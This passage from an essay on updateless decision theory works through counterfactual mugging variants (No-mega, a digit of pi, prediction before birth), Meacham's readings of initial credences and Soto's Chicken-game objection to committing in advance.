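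In a symmetrical version of the puzzle, Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid after the other result. Someone who always pays ends up with $9,900 either way, and someone who always refuses gets nothing. A follower of EDT pays even if she cares only about the actual world, because the two requests are so alike that her paying after tails is good evidence that she would have paid after heads. The case therefore doesn't favour caring about outcomes that aren't actual, though it may seem to at first. In Nesov's version, such evidence could not bring her any money after tails.

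### Which earlier standpoint counts

The figure of $4,950 applies to an agent who knows the rules of the game but not the result of the toss. Nesov's agent was never in that position, because she had not heard of the game before Omega arrived and told her the rules and the result together.

If she judges the choice from a time before she had heard of Omega, she has to consider other beings too. One commenter imagines "No-mega", which gives $10,000 to people who would refuse Omega and nothing to people who would pay. Suppose she will meet No-mega with probability p and otherwise play Omega's game. A plan to pay Omega is then worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and a plan to refuse is worth p × $10,000, so paying is better only if p is below about 33%. If she ignores No-mega because she has in fact met Omega, she needs a reason for using that fact but not the fact that the coin landed tails.

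An updateless agent can answer that she learns from meeting Omega which entry in her policy she is choosing, and that she has no special reason to expect No-mega. Her answer still depends on how likely she would have considered Omega and No-mega before she met either.

Carlsmith suspects that any attractive theory of choice will require something like following the policy one would have committed to from a position of knowing less than one does now. He doesn't know whether that position should be just before the toss, in childhood, before birth, or one that nobody has ever occupied. Earlier positions aren't always better. Someone who belonged to an odd religion as a child would not want to be bound by the policy that looked best to her then.

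Meacham considers three interpretations of "initial credences". They could be the first credences the agent ever had, but he finds that choice arbitrary. They could be her *ur-priors*, the credences she ought to have if she had no evidence at all. Or they could be the initial credences of an ideal person in her situation. A commenter on Dai's post proposes that an AI adopt its creator's standpoint and return whatever its creator would have put in a giant table of responses, given enough time and computing power. Another commenter calls this "pass the buck" decision theory.

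Some critics object that an agent should act on her current credences, whatever her initial ones were. Meacham replies that this begs the question if "should" already means maximizing expected utility by current credences. He thinks we have to judge the theory by whether its prescriptions are intuitively correct. This is a fair answer to someone who sees no point in consulting earlier credences, but it leaves open how far back the agent should go.

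The interpretations have different implications if Omega tossed the coin before the agent existed. In the first case, she learns the result only as an adult, and Omega predicts her choice during her lifetime. In the second, Omega made the prediction before her birth, so no commitment of hers could have caused it. In the third, a machine creates her already certain that the coin landed tails. Meacham discusses similar variations on Newcomb's problem, and his reasoning gives these results.

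| | Prediction in her lifetime | Prediction before her birth | Created certain of tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT or EDT, after updating | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Cohesive, causal, first credences | Pays | Refuses | Refuses |
| Cohesive, evidential, first credences | Pays | Pays | Refuses |
| Cohesive, evidential, ur-priors | Pays | Pays | Pays |

Committing to pay never looked good to the agent in the last column, so an argument that she should pay can't rest on what she would have committed to in advance, or on loyalty to an earlier self. DiGiovanni's agent keeps only the commitments that she or a predecessor actually made, so if there are none, she refuses in all three cases. Dai's AI pays in all three, as long as its designers gave heads and tails equal weight.

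### A digit of π instead of a coin

Carlsmith states the puzzle with a distant digit of π, partly to prevent appeals to other branches of the universe. Using Nesov's dollar amounts, Omega asks the agent for $100 if the digit is odd, and pays her $10,000 if it is even and she would have paid had it been odd. Before she knows the digit, she gives each possibility a credence of 1/2, so paying again has an expected value of $4,950. Omega then tells her that the digit is odd.

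This time, with enough computing power, she could have worked out the digit from the start without Omega telling her, and an ideal reasoner would never have been uncertain about it. If she evaluates policies from an ideal reasoner's standpoint, she gives the even case no weight and refuses, although the same standpoint had her pay when Omega tossed a coin. To pay, she has to evaluate policies from a standpoint that lacks mathematical knowledge as well as evidence. Carlsmith adds that we may also ask how Omega picked the digit. If Omega picked it at random, she was also uncertain about an ordinary event, and an ideal reasoner could share that uncertainty.

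Dai's theory doesn't settle the matter. He gives the AI a "mathematical intuition" that assigns probabilities to the consequences of its outputs, but says that how to handle such uncertainty is an open problem. If the mathematical intuition has already calculated the digit, the AI gives the even case no weight and refuses to pay. Otherwise it may pay.

A commenter on Soto's post suggests that an agent should update on her own calculations but not on her observations. She would pay after the coin toss and refuse after calculating the digit, and she would then never have a reason to avoid thinking. Soto objects that there may be no sharp distinction between what one learns by calculating and what one learns by observing, and that other agents may try to profit by committing themselves before they calculate. The commenter accepts that an agent of this kind will sometimes lose money, but thinks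 this is better than the confusion that comes from not updating on logic.

### Poor priors and failed coordination

Soto's main criticism concerns agents who interact. An agent who lets her actions depend on what she learns can respond well to her circumstances, but others can exploit her by choosing those circumstances. If she fixes her actions in advance, she is harder to exploit but may respond badly. An updateless agent's starting credences determine how she makes this trade-off, and Soto sees no rule that would make it well for all starting credences.

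The game of Chicken shows how sticking to an earlier plan can lead to a bad outcome. Suppose two negotiators can each stay flexible or commit to never giving way. If both stay flexible, each gets 2. If only one commits, she gets 3 and the other gives way and gets 1. If both commit, negotiations collapse and each gets −10. Let c be a negotiator's initial credence that the other will commit. Committing has an expected payoff of 3 − 13c and staying flexible has one of 2 − c, so she commits if c is below 1/12. If both negotiators start with c at 5%, they both commit and each gets −10. Each may see that the other has committed while there is still time to give way, but the policy that looked best at the outset was to ignore this information.

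Yudkowsky replies that updateless agents don't refuse to learn. They respond to new information in the way their past selves would have wanted, so they have no reason to fear it unless someone else is punishing them for having it. Soto agrees and says his argument already assumed this. A negotiator may decide in advance to respond to what she sees, depending on her initial credences. With c at 20%, she would have stayed flexible, because that is worth 1.8 and committing is worth only 0.4.

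He also doubts that more intelligent agents would coordinate better. As a Go player improves, beating a human gets easier, but beating a copy of the player doesn't, because the copy improves too. Soto thinks that reaching an agreement without waste may be more like playing the copy, since cleverer agents can find better ways both to cooperate and to get a larger share. He doesn't claim to show which effect is larger. He accepts that an agent who only wants the highest expected value by her initial credences should be updateless, but argues that such agents may still do worse on average in a complicated world.

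The forum post *Open-minded updatelessness* proposes a partial remedy for agents who committed themselves before thinking of every relevant possibility. When such an agent becomes aware of a new possibility, she revises her initial credences to include it and uses them to reconsider her policy. A negotiator could then change course if she had never imagined that the other side might commit, but not if she had imagined it and thought it unlikely, because learning that it happened doesn't make her aware of a new possibility.

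This also gives Nesov's agent a standpoint for judging Omega's offer. She had never thought of the game, so when Omega describes it, she adds it to her initial credences, with heads and tails equally likely. Learning that the coin landed tails adds no new possibility, so her initial credences stay the same and she pays. But she also becomes aware of No-mega as soon as someone mentions it, and she then has to decide how likely she would have thought it.
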